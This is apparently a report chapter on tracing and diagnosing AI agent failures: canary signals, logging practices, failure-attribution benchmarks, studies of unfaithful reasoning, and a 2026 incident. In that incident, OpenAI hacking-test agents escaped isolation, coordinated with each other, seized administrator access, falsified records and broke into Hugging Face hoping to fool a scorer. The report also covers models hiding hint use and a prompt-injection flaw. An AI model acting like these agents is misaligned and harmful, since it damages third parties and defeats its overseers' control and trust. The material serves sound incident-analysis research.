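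### Counting false matches

A false-match rate of 1.5 percent can produce many false matches because the vendor tests every session in the window. If *N* unrelated sessions fall in the window and each matches by chance with probability *p*, the expected number of false matches is *Np*, even if the sessions are not independent.

Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 short sessions a minute. A two-minute window then contains 20,000 sessions, and a whole day contains 14.4 million:

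| Signal | Chance of a false match (*p*) | Expected in two minutes | Expected in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 writing habits | 1.5% | 300 | 216,000 |
| 6 of 9 writing habits | 0.20% | 40 | 28,800 |
| Random six-character code | 1 in 2.2 billion | 0.000009 | 0.007 |

The first two probabilities come from Chocron and colleagues' tests. The third assumes that every session contains one random code of the same form. Each of the code's six positions can hold any of 36 letters and digits, so there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes.

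Matching on the five writing habits would give the vendor a list of about 301 sessions, only one of them the right one. Suspending everyone on the list would therefore suspend about 300 innocent customers. To expect fewer than one false match among 20,000 sessions, the vendor would need *p* below 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percent. The stricter rule in the second row has a *p* forty times that limit, and it finds only 79 percent of marked conversations.

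Narrowing the window helps only up to a point, because even the shortest window includes every session in progress at that moment. At 0.20 percent, the window would have to contain fewer than 500 sessions, which is three seconds of this vendor's traffic. If the investigator doesn't know which vendor the agent uses, each additional vendor adds its sessions to *N*.

Combining signals reduces *p* by less than it would if the signals were independent. In the hacking exercises, an unmarked session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5 percent. If the features occurred independently, about 1 percent of unmarked sessions would contain at least four of any five. The measured rate was 3.6 percent, presumably because features that suit the same kind of page tend to appear together.

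The investigator could repeat the test with new signals and look for an account that matched twice. If the chance matches were independent, requiring two matches would leave an average of 20,000 × 0.002² = 0.08 false matches, though the right account would pass both rounds only 62 percent of the time. But a large company's account may run thousands of sessions at once, so it could easily match by chance in both rounds.

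Searching for exact codes takes little computation. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching tokens, the units of text the model processes, took about half as long as searching character by character. At that rate, a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as the largest test, though a vendor could divide the work among many machines. Semantic signals need more computation because a classifier has to assess every session.

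### From an account to a person

The method works only if the vendor keeps its customers' inputs, keeps them linked to accounts and agrees to search them. It fails if the operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, because no vendor receives the requests. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the start. They argue that even malicious operators often use hosted models, because these are convenient and more capable.

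The search also needs a legal basis. It is like asking a phone company to scan every call made in a particular minute for one phrase, when nearly all the callers are unconnected to the case. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, limit how many each can make, keep a record of them, and review matches before acting. They assume that an authorised request has a legitimate basis, but much depends on who decides whether it does. A government could use the same search to identify a critic whose agent had only embarrassed it.

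The investigator also usually needs the agent to still be active, so that it can read a planted signal. A partial exception is that any long passage that is unique within the period searched can serve as a canary, even if nobody planted it. Shambaugh's comment declining the code was probably such a passage. A vendor could have searched for it in any logs it had kept from the minutes before the agent responded. Searching the following week's logs would have been much less useful, because by then the exchange was famous and Shambaugh himself was asking several chatbots to research it, so his own account might have appeared among the matches.

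Even a correct match identifies only an account, and the account holder may not be at fault. An attacker may have hijacked the agent or stolen the account's credentials. The account may also belong to a company that runs agents for thousands of customers, and that company would still have to find the user. The law may also not settle who is responsible for the harm. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reported that existing US law may offer no clear way to hold AI companies responsible for break-ins by their agents.

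A match does give the vendor a record of what the model received and produced, which Shambaugh never had. If one vendor had served MJ Rathbun throughout the hours before the attack, its record could have shown whether the operator had asked for the attack. Because the operator switched between vendors, investigators might have had to assemble that record from several of them.

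## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure in an agent's log

Once a vendor has found the right session, or a company has opened its own agent's log, someone has to read the record and work out what went wrong. The failure may appear long after the step that caused it. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well people and language models find the cause. They mostly use logs of failed test tasks, such as fixing code or searching the web, rather than logs of accidents.

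### The information an investigator needs

Aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a company's management down to a pilot's slip. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach to agents. Their scheme has three groups of causes, and the furniture shop's misdirected refund has one from each:

| Group | What it covers | In the refund case | Records to check |
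|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions, and scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools) | The software company wrote no instruction for a double match | Standing instructions, code, history of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | Two orders had the number 4417 | The user's request, what the database returned |
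| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The agent took the first customer instead of asking | Written reasoning, actions |

Each cause suggests a different repair. The software company could add an instruction, the shop could renumber its orders, and the developer could train the model to ask when a search is ambiguous. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only as a label for faulty behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

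They want companies to keep three sets of records. The first is an activity log with the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, because the scaffolding may cut off an error message before the model sees it. The second is documentation of the system, with the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a history of changes to training and code. The third records the tools' versions, the agent's permissions, any errors, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it (such as the contents of a shopping cart). An incident report would contain only the less sensitive parts, and the company would keep the rest for investigators who asked.

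In 2025 researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could see from the public notices that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the harmful output. Without the agent's logs, they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for instructions from its user, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

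General incident databases rarely capture the mechanism of a failure, so *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogued 487 events involving agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

### What agent software keeps by default

Logging defaults varied widely in early 2026. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents recorded model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents unless the programmer switched this off. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many companies use to monitor software. Its conventions for generative AI left out instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone chose to include them, partly to protect sensitive data. A software company that accepted OpenTelemetry's defaults would know how many times the returns agent had called its model and how long each call took, but it would have no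 record of the two names that the database returned.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, recommended that the agent's software log tool use for audit purposes but set no format for doing so. A tool's server could send log messages to the agent's software, but didn't have to. The agent's log might therefore contain a tool's result but nothing about how the tool produced it, and an investigator would have to ask whoever ran the server.

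Written reasoning is also often missing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that only two of the eight agent systems in one large collection of text logs record the agent's reasoning. Even a complete log can't help once the company has deleted it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no inputs or outputs to be kept.

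### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues (2025) created Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The logs average nine steps for systems generated by an algorithm and 29 for those built by hand. For each failure, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred.

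The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. To test a step, one keeps the log before it unchanged, replaces the action at that step with a correct one, and lets the system continue from there to see whether it succeeds.

Suppose the furniture shop's system had included a second agent to check refunds, and the end of its log had read:

| Step | Agent | What happened |
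|---|---|---|
| 5 | Returns | Read an email from Mrs Dunn, who wanted £90 back for order 4417 |
| 6 | Returns | Searched for 4417 without her name; the database returned Mr Abbott and Mrs Dunn |
| 7 | Returns | Chose Mr Abbott, the first on the list |
| 8 | Checking | Confirmed that the chair cost £90 and approved the refund |
| 9 | Returns | Paid Mr Abbott |

Correcting either step 6 or step 7 would have saved the refund. At step 6, searching for both the number and the name would have returned only Mrs Dunn. If searching by number alone was a mistake, step 6 is the decisive error because it comes first. But that search had worked every day until the merger, so an annotator could reasonably excuse it and blame step 7.

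Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake, because the failure is still avoidable until that agent misses it. Their rule gives a third answer for the decisive error, step 8, if the checking agent was supposed to check the payee. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible decisive steps, and this five-line log has at least three.

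Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and step at fault. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent.

### Better scores in 2025 and 2026

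Those scores are now well out of date. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on artificially produced failures, soon beat much larger general models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then tested general models from 2026 without special training. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 with several methods, of which ErrorProbe did best on the short logs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity while the model read each log.

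*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on the whole benchmark. Its method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects forwards and their sources backwards, and has a model choose among the candidates. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and a second agent compared two rankings at step 16. At step 19, the system answered that five films appeared in both top tens, but the correct number was six. The second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table from step 12, and counted the film below it. DeFA therefore identified step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the human annotators had.

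| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *AgenTracer*, as reported by Jin and colleagues | Short / long | not given | 37.3% / 20.7% |
| GPT-5 with ErrorProbe | Short | not given | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, in Zheng and colleagues | Short / long | 65.1% / 67.9% | 52.4% / 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in Zheng and colleagues | Short / long | 61.9% / 78.6% | 46.0% / 39.3% |
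| *ReCast* | Short / long | not given | 45.4% / 33.3% |
| *DeFA* with the model GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different subsets of the logs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log would shift the result by more than three percentage points. Still, the improvement since 2025 is large. An engineer using the best of these methods would look at the wrong step about half the time, though the right step would often be nearby. DeFA came within three steps of the marked error in 72 percent of cases.

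Some of the remaining errors come from the logs rather than the judges. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. They collected 220 failures from three other systems with the inputs included, then tested judges with some of the information removed. A judge with full logs named the right step 30 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the inputs and 17 percent without the inputs or the description of the system. Accuracy at naming the agent fell less, from 66 to 54 percent.

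This is the best experimental support for recording inputs as well as actions. It also means a company with the usual privacy-protecting defaults may be able to tell from its logs which of its agents failed, but not where the failure occurred.

### High scores that don't require a diagnosis

Finding natural failures and labelling them by hand is slow, so researchers also create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of them. To make each one, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected one error there and let the run continue, so they knew where the error was. DeFA identified the right step in 80 percent of a sample of 300 text logs from this benchmark, and ReCast did so in 91 percent of a larger test set.

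Xu and Gao give a good reason to distrust such figures. In one log from *Who&When Pro*, an agent in a text game says that a book is ready to be put in its place, although according to an earlier step the book wasn't there. A judge should have to compare the two steps to spot the mistake. But the injected errors evidently had recognisable wording, because a simple word-counting classifier that saw only one step at a time found the error in all 311 logs from this game and in 95 percent of the 3,276 logs from another system.

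The game logs also contained a cruder clue, which was that the agent's reasoning stopped right after the injected error. A rule that always named the last step with reasoning as the error was right 99.7 percent of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these logs, and both scored almost perfectly. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of general models not trained on the logs fell by at most nine points.

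Natural failures contain fewer such clues. On a different benchmark, the word-counting classifier beat GPT-4.1 on injected errors, 66 percent to 48 percent, but lost on natural ones, 20 percent to 55 percent. The two kinds of failure came largely from different kinds of task, so injection may not be the only reason for the difference. Annotators' habits can also produce clues. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of shopping tasks, always blaming the last step was right 96 percent of the time.

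Xu and Gao did not test ReCast or DeFA, and DeFA did not train on the benchmark. But Xu and Gao's results suggest that scores on the natural failures in Who&When better predict how these tools would do after a real incident.

### Replay as a causal test

A decisive error is defined by an experiment in which someone changes a step, runs the system again and sees whether it succeeds. Few researchers run this experiment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that many evaluators define causes this way but then ask a judge to predict the result. For that study, two language models reviewed 41 papers on failure analysis. One model found one paper that restored an agent to a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other model found three.

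Suppose an engineer does this for the refund, using a copy of Monday's order books and a dummy bank. She restarts the system 20 times from each point in the log:

| Restarted after | Correct refunds | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (the email) | 18 of 20 (90%) | |
| Step 6 (the search) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points |
| Step 7 (the choice of Mr Abbott) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 points |
| Step 8 (the approval) | 0 of 20 | 10 points |

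After step 6 the agent still usually recovers, because it compares the names or asks the shop. After step 7 only the checking agent can save the refund, and it rarely does. If the first five steps lose no points, step 6 accounts for 30 of the 90 points lost, or a third, step 7 for five ninths, and step 8 for one ninth. The engineer doesn't have to decide which step was the mistake.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured each step's share of responsibility for real failures. They write *V*(*h*ₜ) for the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step *t*. The share for step *t* is the drop in this probability, *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ), divided by the success rate from the start. The shares of a failed run add up to one. A step can have a negative share if it partly repaired the damage.

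The team ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software repairs and selected 47 failed runs for study. It restarted the agent 15,576 times, an average of 331 per failure. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, also read the logs and marked the first mistake. They marked 162 steps, and only seven of these were the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the chance of success did not measurably fall. The two GPT-6 models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human software engineer flagged only one of those ten, but there was also no drop at half of the engineer's labeled steps that the team tested.

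Restarting failed runs at the point chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at the point a judge had chosen didn't help.

The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who were looking for the first mistake. A real mistake may do no harm if the agent would probably have failed anyway or could easily recover. The measurements are also noisy. Shen and colleagues usually tested a marked step with 16 restarts on each side, which can miss a small drop, and they confirmed the largest drop with at least 32 on each side in only 13 of the 47 runs. But the experiment shows that a convincing account of where an agent went wrong may point to a step that made no difference.

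A more serious limitation in novel circumstances is that replay cannot identify a mistake the agent always makes, because it compares each step with what the same agent usually does. If the returns agent always chose the first customer when an order number was duplicated, its chance of a correct refund would be zero from the start, so no step could lower it. Shen and colleagues call such tasks "doomed" and exclude them. Of their 150 tasks, 28 failed all eight times, and only 21 had success rates in the middle range that the team could study. For a doomed task, the engineer has to insert a correct action herself and check whether the run then succeeds.

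Even that fails if a run has two independent faults. Suppose the agent had chosen the wrong customer and also typed £900 instead of £90. Correcting either fault alone would still leave a wrong refund, so neither step would count as the decisive error. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who depend on one another. The method averages how much each correction helps over every possible order of making the corrections. Here each correction helps only if it comes second, so each fault gets half the blame.

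### Why two runs differ

A language model normally picks each word at random, favoring more likely words. The same agent with the same inputs can therefore ask Mrs Dunn for her address in one run and pay Mr Abbott in the next. If an engineer changes step 6 and the refund then succeeds once, she can't tell whether the change helped or the agent succeeded by chance. *Causal Agent Replay* adds that when an agent restarts from a step, it makes all the later random choices afresh, so a difference between two runs may come from those choices rather than from that step.

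An investigator needs to compare success rates, which takes many runs. If four of eight reruns succeed, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 22 to 78 percent. If 16 of 32 succeed, the interval is 34 to 66 percent. Eight reruns can reveal that a step made a reliable agent fail most of the time, but not that it slightly lowered a mediocre agent's success rate.

Engineers can switch off the random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Until recently, even this didn't make hosted models repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes customers' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly change the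 total and occasionally change which word is most likely. The company sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

That solves the problem on the model's side for anyone with the same model, software and settings. An investigator can then check that a log is complete by rerunning the recorded inputs, which should produce the recorded outputs. Investigators still need many reruns, because one repeatable run after a change shows only one of the ways the agent might have continued.

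Responses from outside services are harder to reproduce. By the time an engineer investigates, the shop may have corrected its order records, a web page may have changed, and nobody wants to send the £90 again. She can replay the recorded responses until the agent asks for information it didn't request the first time. After that, she needs a working copy of the service.

Coding tasks are among the easiest to rerun, since the whole environment fits on one computer. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the environment by rerunning the recorded commands without a network connection, and compared every result with the log, ignoring differences in details such as times and temporary file names. They could still reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun parts of more varied tasks to check its diagnoses, but this raised its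 accuracy at naming the step that caused the failure only from 30 to 33 percent.

### Whether written reasoning is the real reason

An investigator who can't rerun an agent may still have its written reasoning, which sometimes directly explains why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its reasoning to cheat on a test by skipping the checks on its code, and then did so. In the text-game logs, deleting the reasoning cut the accuracy of three general models by 42 to 46 percentage points. But the errors in those logs came from an instruction deliberately inserted into the agent's prompt, so its reasoning may have been unusually revealing.

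*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and its reasoning should have mentioned this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, and often contained an elaborate argument for the answer.

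In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent.

Training can also make reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting admissions in its transcripts would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement in its behaviour. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

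An investigator could not have detected this from a single transcript, because the evidence was in the training records. This is a good reason for developers to keep the history of changes that Ezell and colleagues call for.

Written reasoning is more reliable when the agent needs it to do the task. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, so it can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still give the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took some working out, and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models nearly always wrote down how they had used the hint.

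This suggests that an agent's written reasoning is good evidence about long plans but weak evidence about quick choices. An agent that spends forty steps breaking into a server will probably have to write down much of what it is doing. It doesn't need to reason in writing to choose the first of two customers, so the log might contain no explanation for step 7 of the refund, or one that played no part in the choice.

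### Evidence from inside the model

A transcript leaves out the numbers that a neural network computes to produce each word. An investigator with the same model and the exact text it received can compute them again, so nobody has to store them. This is another reason to log complete inputs and exact version numbers. However, outsiders can examine a commercial model this way only if its developer gives them access, which Ezell and colleagues recommend for severe incidents.

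Tracing a model's internal activity can show that its written reasoning misrepresents how it reached an answer. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation too hard for it, along with a user's claim to have got 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation with 4 as the result. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to choose an intermediate value that would produce 4. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much shorter than an agent's log.

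A model's internal activity while it reads another agent's log can also help locate the failure. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of seven small models as they read the logs in Who&When. When asked, Qwen 7B named the faulty step in 11 to 14 percent of short logs, depending on the method, while a probe on its activity picked the right step in 48 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of each model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's score when asked to 30 percent.

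The conclusion is plausible, but the probes had the advantage of training on logs with the faulty step marked, while the models got no such examples. The probes may therefore have partly learned where annotators tend to place errors or how faulty steps are worded. They also did no better than the best large models did when simply asked to find the step. Because the probes used the activity of the model reading the log, not that of the agent that failed, they can help an investigator find the faulty step but can't show why the agent took it.

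## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators had to explain a real failure recorded in about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far longer than the longer logs in Who&When, which average 29 steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI was unaware of the attack.

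The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without its usual filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do.

### How the two companies found each other

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

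The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to set the two companies' actions side by side:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and start exchanging messages |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11–12 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
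| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to start stopping the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the companies compare evidence |
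| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

In its first call, then, OpenAI was asking whether it might be a victim. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

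Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and the third-party storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. The credentials alone were weaker evidence, since two attackers can steal or find the same password, but the server name and storage account made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If Hugging Face had the name by 16 July, it had a clue to the agents' owner but could not yet interpret it.

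OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to its own agents more than three weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test. The agents in the test were using an internal server, meant to supply them with software packages, as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server caused it to fail, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Staff had quickly identified the source of the activity, but the people in charge of incident response did not recognise how significant the agents' communication was.

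### What a readable tag would have changed

If every request from OpenAI's agents had carried a signed tag that Hugging Face could read, Hugging Face's staff could have called OpenAI on 13 July, when they cut the agents off, and saved a week. During that week, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and had read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. A call on 13 July might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before then, although its response to the June alert casts some doubt on this.

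A tag would also have ended a risky period of guessing about whose model was responsible. For five days after the disclosure, people outside OpenAI had no public evidence to rule out a Chinese company's model. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks that an attack by such a model would have caused an international crisis.

But a tag would not have kept the agents out. They got in with real users' credentials and through flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and neither method required hiding who they were. OpenAI also had little apparent reason to give these agents a tag for outside websites to read, since it believed they could not reach any. The agents attacked from a machine that a stranger had rented from a cloud company, so the network address led to the wrong customer. They gave malicious files innocent descriptions, and would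 probably have removed a tag that got in their way.

Tags for individual agents might have helped more inside OpenAI. Until early July, many research agents shared one credential for the package server, so nobody could tell from the login which agent had done what. The furniture shop's shared account had the same weakness.

### Names that nobody had verified

The rented machine caused a second attribution problem because its software carried the name CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. This could lead readers to think that the benchmark's makers had been running it. On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had deployed and labelled the software, and ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved. The label was an unsigned tag, so anyone could have written it.

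The agents also had trouble identifying one another. They posted under names they chose themselves, and on the morning of 13 July one admitted it had accidentally posted as somebody else. Within about half an hour, another agent published a public key and began signing its messages. Nineteen agents had published keys by the end of the day, and together they signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nothing showed who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

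### Rebuilding the attack from the outside

Hugging Face began its diagnosis before it knew whose agents it was studying. It could reconstruct the attack in detail partly because the agents had left logs on the rented machine. Staff retrieved some of these logs while shutting down the intrusion and matched them with records from the company's own servers. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier, they recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) called the full reconstruction, released in late July, extremely detailed.

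The staff needed AI models to read this much material, but the hosted models they tried first rejected their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The company reported finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Models also deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted.

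noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day. Saturday 11 July accounts for 7,677 of them, or 44 percent. The agents' message board, which Hugging Face could not see, was also busiest that day, so the two sets of records support each other.

Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Failed attempts still show an investigator what an attacker was looking for. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was cautiously mapping out what it could do. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

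That was a sensible conclusion from the actions, but the summary refers to "the agent" when hundreds of agents had taken part. Hugging Face could see commands arriving from a rented machine, but not the separate agents that sent them or their reasoning. The logs also limit what the company can say about its losses. Dubach points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data was taken.

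### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on the records that Hugging Face lacked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

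The investigators almost worked from a much poorer sample. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and could trace only a quarter of them to an agent in the set. Allowing for messages the search had missed, it estimated that the set contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

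OpenAI then ran a simple search for test agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed that six more came from agents in the set. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95 percent. Some transcripts broke off early or had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they saw a little over 90 percent of the activity.

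The larger set changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators could not work out who had directed whom and did not know that agents had falsified some of their records.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, which is a basic feature of a diagnostic log. They gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they dated step 110 to 14:05. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. Most of the known times came in groups, so the method is probably less accurate for actions outside those groups.

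### What the agents were trying to do

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent passed on its notes. The new agent became a coordinator and, while active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it.

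Many agents helped others even when it hurt their own work. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help everyone else. Other agents pressed those with little budget left to volunteer.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

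The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most had several motives. The scorer was the main one for about 60 percent, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. These results differ from Hugging Face's conclusion and from OpenAI's own report, which describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because securing the solutions would not have removed the motive of an agent that already had its answer and was focused on how it would be scored.

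Wijk and colleagues don't have the same confidence in all their findings:

| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Search of transcripts, checked by tracing random messages | High |
| About 700 joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for the full set of transcripts | An estimate that may include labelling errors |
| Most wanted information about the scorer | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for 100 agents | Preliminary, because they had no time to check the labels in detail |
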